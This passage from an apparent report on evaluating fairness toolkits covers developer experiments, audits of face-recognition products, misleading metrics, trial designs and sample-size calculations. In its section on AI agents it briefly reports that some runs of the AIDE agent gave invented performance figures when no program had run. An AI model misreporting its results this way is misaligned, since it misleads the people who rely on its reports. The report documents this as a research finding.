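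To count cancellations, the evaluator needs a list of projects compiled before anyone knew how they would turn out. The lender could add each project when it first receives a budget or access to applicants' data, then record every quarter whether it was in development, released, paused, merged with another or cancelled. All 20 projects then stay in the denominator, and the evaluator can report that the lender cancelled three, released two above the limit and released 15 within it. Managers seldom announce that they have given up on a project, so the evaluator needs a rule for paused projects, such as counting them as cancelled after a year without work. The list will still miss ideas that people drop before asking for money or data.

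Companies cancel projects for many other reasons, so the evaluator should require the same written confirmation as for any other changed decision, and should find out what the lender did instead. Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and Matz (2020), in *The Managerial Effects of Algorithmic Fairness Activism*, asked people to act as managers deciding whether to adopt AI for hiring and lending. Arguments that algorithmic bias is inescapable led them to abandon AI for manual review, even when AI lowered gender and racial disparities and engineers could improve its fairness. Arguments that compared AI with the status quo had the opposite effect. A toolkit that alarmed managers in the same way might produce many cancellations and leave applicants with less fair decisions. The evaluator should therefore count a cancellation as a change without assuming it is an improvement.

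### Experiments with developers

Few experiments have examined what developers build with and without help on fairness. The largest of the three described here took place in 2019, and the other two appeared in 2024 and 2026. In all three, developers worked on assigned tasks and nobody put their models into use, so the results are evidence of efficacy rather than effectiveness.

For the 2019 experiment, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020), in *Biased Programmers?*, asked about 400 machine-learning engineers to predict people's scores in a maths test from details on a job application. Most were on a university bootcamp, where the task was graded homework, and 60 were freelancers. Each engineer's program made predictions for 20,000 people whose real scores the researchers knew. The researchers randomly assigned the engineers to four conditions:

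- The control group received unrepresentative training data.
- A second group received representative data.
- A third received the unrepresentative data and a non-technical reminder about possible bias.
- A fourth received the unrepresentative data, the reminder and a short, jargon-free paper on how to correct for such data.

According to the trial's registered plan, also titled *Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill and Dell'Acqua, 2019), the unrepresentative data was skewed against women. Engineers earned grades or prizes for accurate predictions about a representative population, so they had a reason to correct for the skew.

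Representative data reduced bias, and the researchers concluded that biased data caused most of the biased predictions. A third of the benefit arose because engineers with representative data worked longer and responded more to incentives. The reminder made predictions more accurate, but mainly by making them less erratic. Engineers who understood the technical paper reduced bias, but most did not follow its advice, and their programs did worse than those of engineers who received only the reminder.

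Accuracy can improve without much change in bias. Suppose three women each score 100 and a program predicts 70, 90 and 110. The predictions miss by about 17 points on average, and their mean is 10 points too low. If the predictions become 85, 90 and 95, the average miss falls to 10 points, but their mean is still 10 points too low. An evaluator who measured only accuracy would overestimate what the reminder achieved.

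The researchers also found no evidence that women, engineers from minority groups or engineers who scored low on an implicit bias test wrote less biased programs. An evaluator therefore cannot assume that a more diverse team has built a fairer model. The paper gives the direction of most of these effects but not their size, so it is hard to judge how much a reminder helps compared with better data.

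*JupyterLab in Retrograde* (Harrison, Bryson and colleagues, 2024) tested Retrograde, a tool that displays fairness notices inside a coding notebook, where data scientists write and run code in small steps. Retrograde traces each version of the data, so it can compare errors between racial groups even after someone has deleted the race column. It also warns about missing data and about features that may stand in for race or gender.

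Fifty-one data scientists spent about two hours building a model to approve or reject loans without human oversight. The researchers randomly assigned 17 to see notices throughout, 17 to see them only near the end and 17 to see none. The table describes the models they built. An F1 score combines the share of a model's approvals that are correct with the share of qualified applicants it approves. A false negative is the rejection of a qualified applicant, and a false positive is the approval of an unqualified one. Each gap is the difference between the racial groups with the highest and lowest figures, averaged over participants.

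| Result | No notices | Notices near the end | Notices throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used race or gender as a feature | 12 of 17 | 11 of 17 | 5 of 17 |
| Used ZIP code as a feature | 9 of 17 | 11 of 17 | 8 of 17 |
| Filled in missing values | 5 of 17 | 6 of 17 | 8 of 17 |
| Average F1 score | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| Gap in F1 score | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| Gap in false-negative rate | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
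| Gap in false-positive rate | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.16 |

The clearest result was for the use of race and gender, where the difference was 12 against 5 in favour of notices throughout the task. If those notices had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least that large in their favour only about 2 per cent of the time. Timing seems to matter, because participants who saw the notices near the end could have gone back and removed these features, but few did. One explained that the notices "only popped up at the end". A toolkit that runs just before release, as the lender's does, may have the same weakness.

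The evidence on errors is less consistent. The gap in F1 scores narrowed, but the gap in false positives did not. The gap in false negatives, which is closest to the lender's measure of wrongful rejections, also fell, but the models varied so much that the drop could easily be chance. Harrison and colleagues did not test the differences between conditions statistically because the groups were so small, and they warn against treating the counts as general proportions.

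Participants who saw notices were also less comfortable with deploying their models. Among those without notices, 47 per cent said they would not be comfortable, compared with 65 per cent of those who saw notices throughout and 76 per cent of those who saw them near the end. However, everyone had to submit a model, so the experiment could not show whether any of them would have cancelled a real project.

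*Evaluating Behavior Change Interventions for Responsible Data Science* (Dong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured both process and the built system. The researchers asked 12 experienced data scientists to each build one model without help and another, from a different dataset, at least a day later. For the second model, six first read a short text about unfairness and six used Aequitas, a toolkit that checks models for bias. To measure process, the researchers counted how many of 12 responsible practices each person followed. To measure the built system, they calculated each model's false discovery rate, the share of its positive predictions that are wrong, and divided the disadvantaged group's rate by the other group's. A ratio of 1 means the rates are equal.

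With help, the average number of responsible practices rose from 2.8 to 5.7 among those who read the text and from 3.7 to about 8 among those who used Aequitas, so an evaluator who measured only process would have judged both successful. The ratio fell from 2.45 to 1.18 with Aequitas, but only from 2.05 to 1.65 with the text, a drop that could be due to chance.

Everyone did the unaided task first, so practice could explain some of the improvement. Practice is less likely to explain all of the improvement with Aequitas, because the other group had the same practice and its models improved less. Average accuracy with Aequitas fell from 0.61 to 0.58, but the study was too small to show whether this drop was more than chance.

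### Systems that AI agents build

Language models often include sensitive characteristics in the systems they write. In *From If-Statements to ML Pipelines*, Bui, Heilmann and colleagues (2026) asked language models to write programs that train predictive models for seven tasks, including credit scoring. The programs used characteristics such as race, sex and age as features in about 88 per cent of cases. The language models were selective in what they included. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, included 89.1 per cent of the sensitive characteristics but only 11.0 per cent of irrelevant ones, such as a person's favourite colour.

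When the researchers asked for explicit if-then rules instead, sensitive characteristics appeared in about 59 per cent of cases. Searching an agent's code for rules such as "reject if" would therefore miss much of the problem, so the lender's evaluator should list the features each trained model uses. Bui and colleagues did not measure the errors of the resulting models, so their figures show a risk of discrimination but not its extent.

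In *Be Fair! Can Machine Learning Engineering Agents Adhere to Fairness Constraints?*, Richter, Stoyanovich and Schelter (2026) asked two agents, AIDE and Amazon's MLZero, to build systems that detect skin cancer in photographs. The first of four instructions did not mention fairness. The second added "Be fair towards skin tone", the third specified a measure of fairness, and the fourth also suggested methods for improving it. Each agent ran seven times with each instruction, and the researchers tested the finished models on 656 images that the agents had not seen.

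None of AIDE's programs read the skin-tone data with the first two instructions. Three of seven tried to improve fairness when the instruction specified a measure, and all seven did when it also suggested methods. These attempts did not make the models fairer. The programs often gave more weight to images of rarer skin tones, but this did not fix the models' performance on the darkest skin, which was often close to guessing. A program written by experts achieved a much smaller gap between skin tones and better overall performance, so fairer models were possible.

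This is unusually clear evidence that process can improve without changing the built system. The researchers call the study exploratory, and current agents may do better than the ones tested, which ran on OpenAI models from 2025. But evaluators will probably still need to test the model itself. Before the researchers fixed a fault in AIDE, some of its runs reported invented performance figures even though no program had run successfully.

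### A public audit of commercial products

The best-known evidence about commercial products is older. In May 2017, *Gender Shades* tested systems from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii (sold as Face++) that classify faces as male or female. The auditors sent the companies the results that December and published them, naming the companies, in February 2018. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) tested the three products again in August 2018, along with products from Amazon and Kairos that the first audit had not covered. The gap in the table is the highest error rate minus the lowest, in percentage points, among four groups defined by sex and skin tone.

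| Company | Overall error, 2017 | Overall error, 2018 | Gap, 2017 | Gap, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Microsoft | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Megvii | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| Amazon | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4 |
| Kairos | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5 |

All three audited companies had released new versions, and the gaps narrowed because the products improved for darker-skinned women, who had faced the highest error rates. Their error rates fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, while those for lighter-skinned men barely changed.

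Amazon and Kairos are a poor control group because nobody had tested their products in 2017. Amazon's gap might have fallen from 50 points or not moved at all. The auditors had also chosen the first three companies partly for their market share, not at random. Raji and Buolamwini then added Amazon because it was promoting its technology to police, and Kairos because it had engaged publicly with the audit, so the audit may have influenced Kairos too. Press coverage and wider concern about face recognition could have affected all five companies.

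The audit probably prompted some of the improvement, since IBM and Microsoft both referred to it when they announced their new versions. How much the products would have improved without it is unknown. An evaluator should also record withdrawals. IBM left the face-recognition market and shut down its service in June 2020, so anyone who sampled the products on sale after that would have missed the largest change.

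### How a better score can mislead

IBM's own test of its new version found an error rate of 3.46 per cent for darker-skinned women, whereas Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97 per cent. IBM had counted only predictions its system made with more than 99 per cent confidence. A lender could produce a similar improvement by leaving borderline applicants out of its test, even though a small change in the model matters most for them.

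A fairness metric can also be unsuitable for the system's use. To imitate past discrimination, Harrison and colleagues gave their participants data in which the loan provider had approved 13 per cent of Black applicants and 60 per cent of white ones. If errors were measured against those decisions, a model that copied them perfectly would have no gap in error rates, but it would still approve the two groups at those same unequal rates. The lender's evaluator should measure errors against whether people repay, because past approvals may contain the unfairness that the toolkit is supposed to reduce.

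A system may improve only for the groups or tasks that somebody measured. Suppose that 100 loan applicants in each of four groups would have repaid, and that a model wrongly rejects 5 white men, 15 white women, 15 Black men and 5 Black women. The wrongful rejection rate is 10 per cent for men, women, white applicants and Black applicants, so a toolkit that checks sex and race separately would find no gap, even though the model wrongly rejects white women and Black men three times as often as white men and Black women. Gender Shades avoided this error by combining sex and skin tone, but it covered only one task. NIST tested 189 face-recognition algorithms in 2019 on a different task, deciding whether two photographs show the same person. It found false-positive rates 10 to 100 times higher for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm.

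A team can also close a gap by making results worse for everyone else. In the next example, 1,000 applicants from the disadvantaged group and 4,000 others would have repaid. One team improves its model for the disadvantaged group, while another raises the threshold for everyone else.

| Version | Disadvantaged group wrongly rejected | Others wrongly rejected | Gap | Total wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
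| Original model | 180 (18%) | 400 (10%) | 8 points | 580 |
| Improved model | 110 (11%) | 400 (10%) | 1 point | 510 |
| Higher threshold for others | 180 (18%) | 680 (17%) | 1 point | 860 |

Both teams reduce the gap to one point. The first prevents 70 wrongful rejections, while the second adds 280 and helps nobody in the disadvantaged group. The evaluator can tell them apart by reporting each group's rate alongside the gap.

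A ratio also doesn't show which group's rate changed. The fall from 2.45 to 1.18 that Dong and colleagues found with Aequitas could have happened because the disadvantaged group's rate dropped from 24.5 to 11.8 per cent while the other group's stayed at 10 per cent, or because the disadvantaged group's rate stayed at 24.5 per cent while the other group's rose from 10 to about 21 per cent.

Even the number of groups can change the score. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents discriminate in hiring, lending and medical triage, includes a proof that chance makes the gap between the highest and lowest results grow with the number of groups. If the system treats every group alike and the random variation follows a bell curve, the gap will be 2.25 times as large on average with six groups as with two. A lender that merged six ethnic categories into two could therefore report a much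 smaller gap without changing its model, so the evaluator should use the same categories for every version.

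## Attributing a change to the tool: comparison groups and sample sizes

If the gaps in the lender's released models narrow in the year after the toolkit arrives, better data or a regulator's inquiry could also be the reason. The evaluator should therefore, if possible, compare teams that had the toolkit with teams that did not. The comparison is most reliable when teams are chosen at random to receive the toolkit.

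### Randomising teams

The lender could give the toolkit to 20 of its 40 teams, chosen at random, and to the other 20 a year later. Skilled developers and concerned managers should then be about equally common in both groups. The evaluator has to assign whole teams because the members of a team build one model together. In *AI LEGO*, each team tried every tool in turn. That design suits short laboratory tasks but not the lender, whose teams would still know how to look for gaps after the toolkit was taken away.

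Large companies can run trials like this. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes how Meta compared engineers who received AI-written code changes with a control group who did not. For later versions of the tool, Meta dropped the control group so that every engineer would get the best version immediately. The lender's managers may be tempted to do the same, so they should agree on the length of the trial before it starts.

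Evaluators should not rely on developers' opinions to judge a tool's effect. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, randomly allowed or forbade AI tools for each of the developers' tasks. The developers estimated afterwards that AI had cut their working time by 20 per cent, but tasks took 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed.

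People can also undermine random assignment. When the same research organisation, METR (2026), ran a second experiment with newer tools, 30 to 50 per cent of the developers it surveyed said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks assigned to the no-AI condition. METR concluded that the results were unreliable and probably understated the benefit of AI. The lender's evaluator can reduce this problem by including every release recorded in the release system and analysing each team in its original group, even if the team never opens the toolkit.

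A trial also relies on the control teams working as they would have anyway. If they copy methods from colleagues who have the toolkit, the difference between the groups shrinks. Copying would show up as disaggregated evaluations, or code from the toolkit, in the control teams' projects. The lender could prevent some of it by assigning whole departments to each group, but it would then have fewer units to compare.

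Berman and colleagues point out that experiments generally assume the intervention stays the same, whereas many responsible AI tools are software that keeps changing. If results jump in all the teams with the toolkit just after an update, the update is a likely cause. The average for the year would then combine results from different versions, and the lender may no longer use any of them. The simplest solution is to freeze the version for the length of the trial. If that is impossible, the evaluator should report results for each version as well as the average.

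### Introducing the toolkit in stages

Managers may refuse to leave half the teams without the toolkit for a year, or the lender may have enough trainers for only ten teams at a time. The lender could then give the toolkit to ten more randomly chosen teams after each round of releases until all 40 have it. Medical researchers call this a stepped-wedge trial. Hemming and Taljaard (2020), in *Reflection on modern methods*, accept such reasons for using this design but prefer a trial with separate groups where feasible. Their main concern is that the results without the intervention come from systematically earlier dates than the results with it.

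In the invented figures below, the toolkit has no effect, but fewer models exceed the lender's limit in each round because the lender's data is improving.

| Round of releases | Teams without the toolkit | Teams with the toolkit | Releases above the limit, in both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 0 | 30% |
| 2 | 30 | 10 | 28% |
| 3 | 20 | 20 | 26% |
| 4 | 10 | 30 | 24% |
| 5 | 0 | 40 | 22% |

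Over the whole year, 28 per cent of releases without the toolkit exceed the limit, compared with 24 per cent of releases with it, so a toolkit that has no effect appears to lower the rate by four percentage points. Comparing teams within the same round removes this error, but only the middle three rounds include teams both with and without the toolkit.

Analysts usually fit a statistical model to the results from all the rounds, and these models often assume that every team follows the same trend over time. That assumption would be wrong if, for example, the mortgage teams received better data in the third round and the credit-card teams did not. The evaluator can test it by repeating the analysis within each type of loan. If the estimated effect changes a lot, the trends probably differed.

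Teams waiting for the toolkit may start using it early, and teams that have just received it may take a while to change their habits. The evaluator should be able to see both in the logs. Hemming and Taljaard suggest allowing a transition period before collecting results under the new conditions, so the evaluator could leave out each team's first release with the toolkit.

The random order is worth keeping. Hargreaves, Prost and colleagues (2015) argue in *How important is randomisation in a stepped wedge trial?* that randomisation removes the possibility of systematic bias in who goes first. They were discussing a planned study whose investigators had decided against randomising hospital wards. If the lender's teams volunteered for the early places, the second round would compare its keenest teams with everyone else.

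### Comparing changes before and after

Evaluators often arrive after some teams have chosen to use the toolkit. The best option is then usually to compare the change in those teams with the change in teams that have not adopted it, a method called difference-in-differences. In this invented example, 20 teams adopted the toolkit at the end of the second year.

| Releases above the limit | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
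|---|---|---|---|
| Teams that adopted the toolkit | 34% | 30% | 20% |
| Other teams | 36% | 34% | 30% |

Between the second and third years, the adopters improved by ten points and the others by four:

(20 − 30) − (30 − 34) = −6

The estimate is that the toolkit reduced releases above the limit by six percentage points. *Designing Difference in Difference Studies With Staggered Treatment Adoption* (Freedman, Hollingsworth and colleagues, 2023) explains that the groups need not start at the same level. However, the estimate assumes that they would have changed by the same amount without the toolkit, which is known as parallel trends. It also assumes that the adopters did not change their behaviour in anticipation of the toolkit.

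Nobody can observe what the adopters would have done without the toolkit, but earlier years give some indication. Between the first and second years, the adopters improved by four points and the others by two. If the adopters had continued to gain two points a year on the others, the toolkit could account for only four of the six points. When volunteers adopt first, the evaluator should expect them to have been improving faster beforehand, because teams that care about fairness will probably have already begun to improve.

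A team might also adopt the toolkit after an unusually bad release. Its next model would probably be better anyway, and evaluators would mistake this return to normal for an effect of the toolkit. A sudden deterioration just before adoption is a sign that this may have happened.

Passing a check on earlier trends is weak reassurance. *Investigating Impacts of Health Policies Using Staggered Difference-in-Differences* (2023) examined whether an online consultation system had changed how many antibiotics doctors prescribed. The usual check found no significant difference before adoption among the late adopters. But when the researchers assumed that the small earlier difference would have continued in a straight line, the estimated effect was no longer significant in any period. The lender's evaluator should report the result both with and without that assumption.

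Studies of AI coding tools offer ways to choose the untreated teams. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025) used configuration files to determine when open-source projects adopted the Cursor code editor. It matched these projects with non-adopters using propensity scores, which estimate how likely a project was to adopt based on its characteristics. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) also used later adopters as a comparison for earlier ones. Later adopters would suit the lender well because they eventually chose the toolkit too. However, matching cannot correct for unmeasured differences, such as a manager's private enthusiasm for fairness.

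A team that has adopted the toolkit should no longer serve as a comparison for teams that adopt it later. Freedman and colleagues show that analysts can make this comparison without noticing when they use a two-way fixed effects model, a common form of regression. If the early adopters are still improving because of the toolkit, the comparison makes the later adopters' progress look smaller than it is.

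### Several tools arriving together

A lender concerned about fairness may introduce a toolkit, a Model Card template and a release checklist in the same month. If the same 20 teams receive all three, even a perfect randomised trial can measure only their combined effect. That may be enough if the lender intends to keep or drop all three together.

To separate the effects of two tools, an evaluator could randomly assign ten teams to the toolkit, ten to Model Cards, ten to both and ten to neither. All 40 teams then help estimate each tool's effect, because 20 have the toolkit and 20 do not, and the same is true of Model Cards. This works well if each tool has about the same effect with or without the other. Testing whether the tools work better in combination takes about four times as many teams for an effect of the same size.

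When random assignment is impossible, the lender can at least introduce the tools several releases apart. The evaluator should keep a dated list of everything else that could affect fairness, including new data, training and staff changes. If a result appears in every team starting the same week, including teams without the toolkit, something on that list probably caused it.

### When there is no comparison group

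If every team received the toolkit at once and nobody kept earlier results, an evaluator can still document how the toolkit contributed to particular releases. To do this, the evaluator has to find evidence for every step and consider other plausible explanations. Berman and colleagues recommend recording confounders even when an evaluator can't remove their influence, so that readers can judge the claim.

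For example, the toolkit's report shows a gap of eight points on 3 March. A developer cites the report in a message the next day, the team gives more weight to applicants from the disadvantaged group, and the model it releases on 20 March has a gap of two points. But new income data also arrived on 10 March. Separating the two effects is easier in software than in medicine, because the evaluator can retrain the model with the new data but without the reweighting. If the gap still falls to two points, the data probably explains the improvement.

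An evaluator who does this for 12 releases can say that the toolkit contributed to 12 improvements, but not how much it reduced gaps across the lender, because they don't know what would have prompted the teams to act without it. When there are too many confounders to deal with, such as a workplace culture that supports the tool, Berman and colleagues suggest studying them as possible signs of when a tool works.

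### Why differences in treatment are easier to detect

Even a well-designed comparison can be too small to reveal a real effect. Mant and Hicks (1995), in *Detecting differences in quality of care*, showed that the sample size needed depends strongly on what the evaluator measures. They asked how much data it would take to tell two hospitals apart by their death rates after heart attacks, and how much by the treatments they gave.

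Trials had already shown that four treatments prevented deaths: aspirin, clot-dissolving drugs, beta blockers and ACE inhibitors. Mant and Hicks estimated that 30 per cent of patients would die if a hospital used none of them, and 14 per cent if it used them whenever appropriate. They could therefore convert any death rate in between into a level of treatment. A rate of 25 per cent corresponds to 31 per cent use:

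(30 − 25) ÷ (30 − 14) = 0.31

They then imagined two hospitals with identical patients and 450 heart-attack admissions a year. One used none of the treatments, so 30 per cent of its patients died.

| Death rates in the two hospitals | Data needed to detect the difference in deaths | Data needed to detect the difference in treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 30% and 21% | 1 year | 12 patients per hospital |
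| 30% and 25% | 3 years | 27 patients per hospital |
| 30% and 29% | 73 years | 4 months |

Most of the advantage comes from the larger difference in treatment rates. In the middle row, treatment rates differ by 31 percentage points and death rates by 5. The number of patients needed falls roughly with the square of the difference, so a difference 6.2 times as large needs about one thirty-eighth as many. The rest comes from treatment rates varying less by chance when one of them is zero.

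Mant and Hicks acknowledge that death rates can reflect aspects of care missing from their list, such as the skill of the cardiac arrest team. A later paper, *Process versus outcome indicators in the assessment of quality of health care* (2001), argues that outcome measures are worth improving only where differences in care could change the outcome substantially and the outcome is common enough to reveal those differences.

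### The lender's sample size

The same calculation works for a trial of the toolkit. A release is defective if its gap exceeds the lender's limit. Suppose no team currently runs disaggregated evaluations and 30 per cent of releases are defective. With the toolkit, teams evaluate 31 per cent of releases and the defective share falls to 25 per cent.

The evaluator wants 80 per cent power, meaning an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of this size if it exists. A two-sided significance level of 5 per cent means that a useless toolkit would produce a significant result, in either direction, 5 per cent of the time. If p₁ and p₂ are the two proportions and p̄ is their average, the number of releases needed in each arm (each group of the trial) is:

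n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

For the fall in defective releases from 0.30 to 0.25, n is about 1,251. For the rise in evaluations from 0 to 0.31, it is about 20.2. A continuity correction then allows for the fact that releases come in whole numbers:

Corrected n = (n ÷ 4) × [1 + √(1 + 4 ÷ (n × difference))]²

The evaluator needs 1,291 releases per arm to detect the fall in defective releases, but only 27 per arm to detect the rise in evaluations.

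These figures treat every release as independent, but releases from the same team tend to be alike. Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge (2015), in *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, give the standard adjustment, which is to multiply the sample by the design effect:

Design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

Here m is the number of releases from each team. The ICC, or intracluster correlation coefficient, is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between teams. It is 0 if releases from the same team are no more alike than releases from different teams, and 1 if each team's releases all give the same result.

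Each team makes five releases a year. If the ICC is 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.1 = 1.4, and the numbers of teams per arm are:

Evaluations: 27 × 1.4 ÷ 5 = 7.6, or 8 teams

Defective releases: 1,291 × 1.4 ÷ 5 = 361.5, or 362 teams

With 20 teams in each arm, the lender's one-year trial can probably detect the change in process but has little chance of detecting the change in its models. The share of defective models would have to fall from 30 per cent to about 10 per cent for the trial to have 80 per cent power.

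Running the trial for longer would not solve the problem. With an ICC of 0.1, a team's releases provide no more information than ten independent ones (1 ÷ 0.1), however many the team makes. Twenty teams therefore provide at most the equivalent of 200 independent releases, far short of 1,291. Mant and Hicks could wait for more patients because they were comparing two particular hospitals. The lender's evaluators want to know what the toolkit does for teams in general, so they need more teams.

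### How far to trust the calculation

The ICC of 0.1 is an assumption. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives 0.1 as the top of the usual range for teaching programmes and clinical sites. The table shows the number of teams per arm for other ICC values.

| ICC | Design effect | Teams to detect the rise in evaluations | Teams to detect the fall in defective releases |
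|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 6 | 259 |
| 0.01 | 1.04 | 6 | 269 |
| 0.1 | 1.40 | 8 | 362 |
| 0.33 | 2.32 | 13 | 600 |
| 0.965 | 4.86 | 27 | 1,255 |

The higher ICC values are realistic for process measures. Hemming, Taljaard and colleagues (2023), in *Sample size determination for external pilot cluster randomised trials*, report that process measures tend to have higher ICCs than clinical outcomes because they depend on how staff at each site behave. In a large set of process measures from maternity care, a quarter had an ICC above about 0.33. The figure of 0.965 comes from *Intracluster correlation coefficients for the Brazilian Multicenter Study on Preterm Birth (EMIP)*, where hospitals differed sharply in their use of one steroid. Development teams may differ in the same way, with some running the toolkit before every release and others never running it. The lender's 40 teams would still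 be enough at an ICC of 0.33 but, by this formula, not at 0.965.

Copying between teams also increases the sample size needed. If control teams start evaluating 10 per cent of their releases, the evaluator needs about 66 releases per arm instead of 27. With an ICC of 0.1, that means 19 teams per arm instead of 8, and the two arms together would use almost every team the lender has.

The formula also underestimates the required sample size when there are few teams, because it relies on an approximation that works best with many. Suppose that, in a trial with eight teams per arm, only three teams do any evaluations, and all three have the toolkit. If we compare the number of teams doing evaluations in each arm, a useless toolkit would produce a difference at least this large, in either direction, about 20 per cent of the time. Rutterford and colleagues mention adding one team to each arm as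 a simple correction, but generally advise against trials with few groups. Unequal team sizes increase the required sample size further, by as much as 64 per cent in the simulations in *The Effect of Cluster Size Variability on Statistical Power in Cluster-Randomized Trials*.

Some methods of analysis produce too many false positives when there are few groups. In *Increased risk of type I errors in cluster randomised trials*, Kahan, Forbes and colleagues (2016) simulated trials of a useless treatment in six groups of patients. Two common methods found a significant effect in 8 to 19 per cent of trials instead of the intended 5 per cent. There were still slightly too many false positives with 70 groups, although researchers often treat 40 as enough to avoid the problem. The lender's evaluator should either apply a correction for small samples or compare team averages, since both approaches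 kept the rate close to 5 per cent in the simulations.

A more basic weakness is the assumption that evaluating 31 per cent of releases reduces the defective share from 30 to 25 per cent. Mant and Hicks could convert treatment into deaths because randomised trials had measured how many deaths each drug prevented. The lender has no equivalent evidence. For its figures to hold, evaluation would have to correct a little over half of the defective releases it covers:

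0.31 × 0.30 × 0.54 = 0.05

If it corrected only a fifth of them, the defective share would fall to about 28 per cent, and the evaluator would need more than 8,000 releases per arm to detect the change. With 27 releases, the evaluator could still easily detect an increase in evaluations, but would learn very little about the models. Mant and Hicks consider it inappropriate to monitor a process without evidence that it improves outcomes.

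### Getting more information from 40 teams

Classifying releases as defective or acceptable discards information, because a gap just above the limit counts the same as an enormous one. The evaluator can use the size of the gap instead. For a continuous measure, Rutterford and colleagues give this formula, where σ is the standard deviation of the gaps and Δ is the change to detect:

n = (1.96 + 0.842)² × 2σ² ÷ Δ²

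If the gaps follow a bell curve, a fall in the defective share from 30 to 25 per cent corresponds to a drop of about 0.15 standard deviations in the average gap. Detecting that drop requires 697 releases per arm instead of 1,291, or 196 teams instead of 362 with the same design effect.

Testing each model several times can further reduce the number of teams needed. Each test uses a limited sample of applicants, which adds variation to the measured gaps, and averaging tests on different applicants reduces that variation. Suppose that 10 per cent of the variation comes from differences between teams, 30 per cent from real differences between a team's releases, and 60 per cent from the choice of applicants. Testing every model on four separate samples cuts the variation from the choice of applicants to 15 per cent of the original total, and the requirement falls to 133 teams per arm.

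The improvement is limited because testing cannot remove the differences between teams or between their releases. Even with perfect measurement of every model, the lender would need 112 teams per arm. But the added precision makes a larger effect easier to detect. With four tests of each model, a trial of 20 teams per arm could detect a drop in gaps equivalent to the defective share falling from 30 to about 18 per cent, whereas the simpler measure required a fall to about 10 per cent.

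A study also needs far fewer teams if it compares each release with the version the team had ready before opening the toolkit's report, because lasting differences between teams largely cancel out. The measured difference leaves out improvements that teams made earlier because they knew the toolkit would check their model, and it may include corrections they would have made anyway. The control teams can help with the second problem if they also save a version at the same point before each release.

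## Measuring effects on people and where the patient analogy fails

When the lender releases a fairer model, it changes the built system, but the outcome depends on what then happens to applicants. Donabedian could assume that anyone evaluating a hospital would know who its patients were. This assumption often fails for responsible AI tools, because the effects of AI systems on people tend to be diffuse, delayed and hard to attribute to one tool. Medicine faces versions of all three problems, but it copes by using records and research that AI development mostly lacks.

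### People nobody has counted

A hospital patient has a name, an admission date and a medical record, so an evaluator can list everyone who had a particular operation in March and find out how many were alive in June. Some medical benefits are harder to see. A screening programme may prevent a few deaths among many thousands of people, and most of those it saves will never know. Researchers keep a register of everyone the programme invited so they can compare whole groups.

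The lender can measure its effects on people more easily than most organisations that use AI, because every applicant leaves a record, but its records omit people who never applied because they expected to be rejected. Other systems have no list of the people they affect. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of changes to Google's search algorithms that cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60 to 80 per cent. The outlets could measure their losses, but readers who stopped coming across their reporting would hardly have noticed.

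Each person's loss may also be too small for them to investigate. If a pricing model overcharges 200,000 borrowers by $3 a month, each loses $36 a year, and together they lose $7.2 million.

Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 AI incidents with the risks that the companies involved had disclosed to US investors. The disclosures covered the relevant type of risk for 67 per cent of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for only 2 per cent of harms to society, such as damage to democratic processes. The researchers attribute this gap to the lack of a single victim who can hold the company to account when a harm falls on everyone. Companies write these disclosures for investors, so they may know about more harms than they mention. But an evaluator who starts from a company's published list of risks will probably miss the harms that have no obvious victim.

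Governments can also overlook what their AI policies deliver to people. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) takes its title from Amartya Sen's terms for formal institutions and for what they deliver to people. It draws on interviews with nine members of the council that advises North Carolina on AI and on 49 policy documents from 19 US states. North Carolina tells its agencies to keep inventories of their AI systems and to notify people whom the systems may affect, but the same policy states that it creates no enforceable right. Someone whose claim for benefits fails can appeal through the ordinary procedure, but has little reason to question the AI's role without knowing that AI was involved.

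The people affected were also largely absent when officials made the policy. "The big gap is the average North Carolinian," one council member said, and another heard more from vendors than from constituents. Gaikwad and colleagues did not interview residents either, so their study shows who was missing from the discussion but not how the state's systems had affected them.

Before choosing outcome measures, the lender's evaluator should list everyone the credit model could affect, including joint borrowers and people who abandoned an application. In the final report, the evaluator should state which of these groups they could not count.

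### Effects that appear after the model has gone

Doctors also have to wait for outcomes, sometimes for decades, as Donabedian noted. They partly rely on earlier signs that trials have linked to the outcome. For example, trials have shown that drugs that lower blood pressure also prevent strokes, so a doctor can adjust a dose within weeks instead of waiting to see who has a stroke. This evidence remains useful because the drug stays the same, just as an aspirin tablet today has the same active ingredient as one from a 1980s trial.

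Medicine can therefore move slowly. *Implementation of scientific evidence into rheumatological care* reports an average delay of more than ten years between the publication of research and its use in health care. The lender replaces each model about every ten weeks, so the model that assessed a group of borrowers is no longer in use by the time the lender learns how they fared. AI tools in medicine have the same problem. Jacob, Brasier and colleagues (2025), in *AI for IMPACTS Framework for Evaluating the Long-Term Real-World Impacts*, reviewed 44 studies on how to judge AI tools for clinicians and concluded that traditional evaluation methods have difficulty keeping up with the technology.

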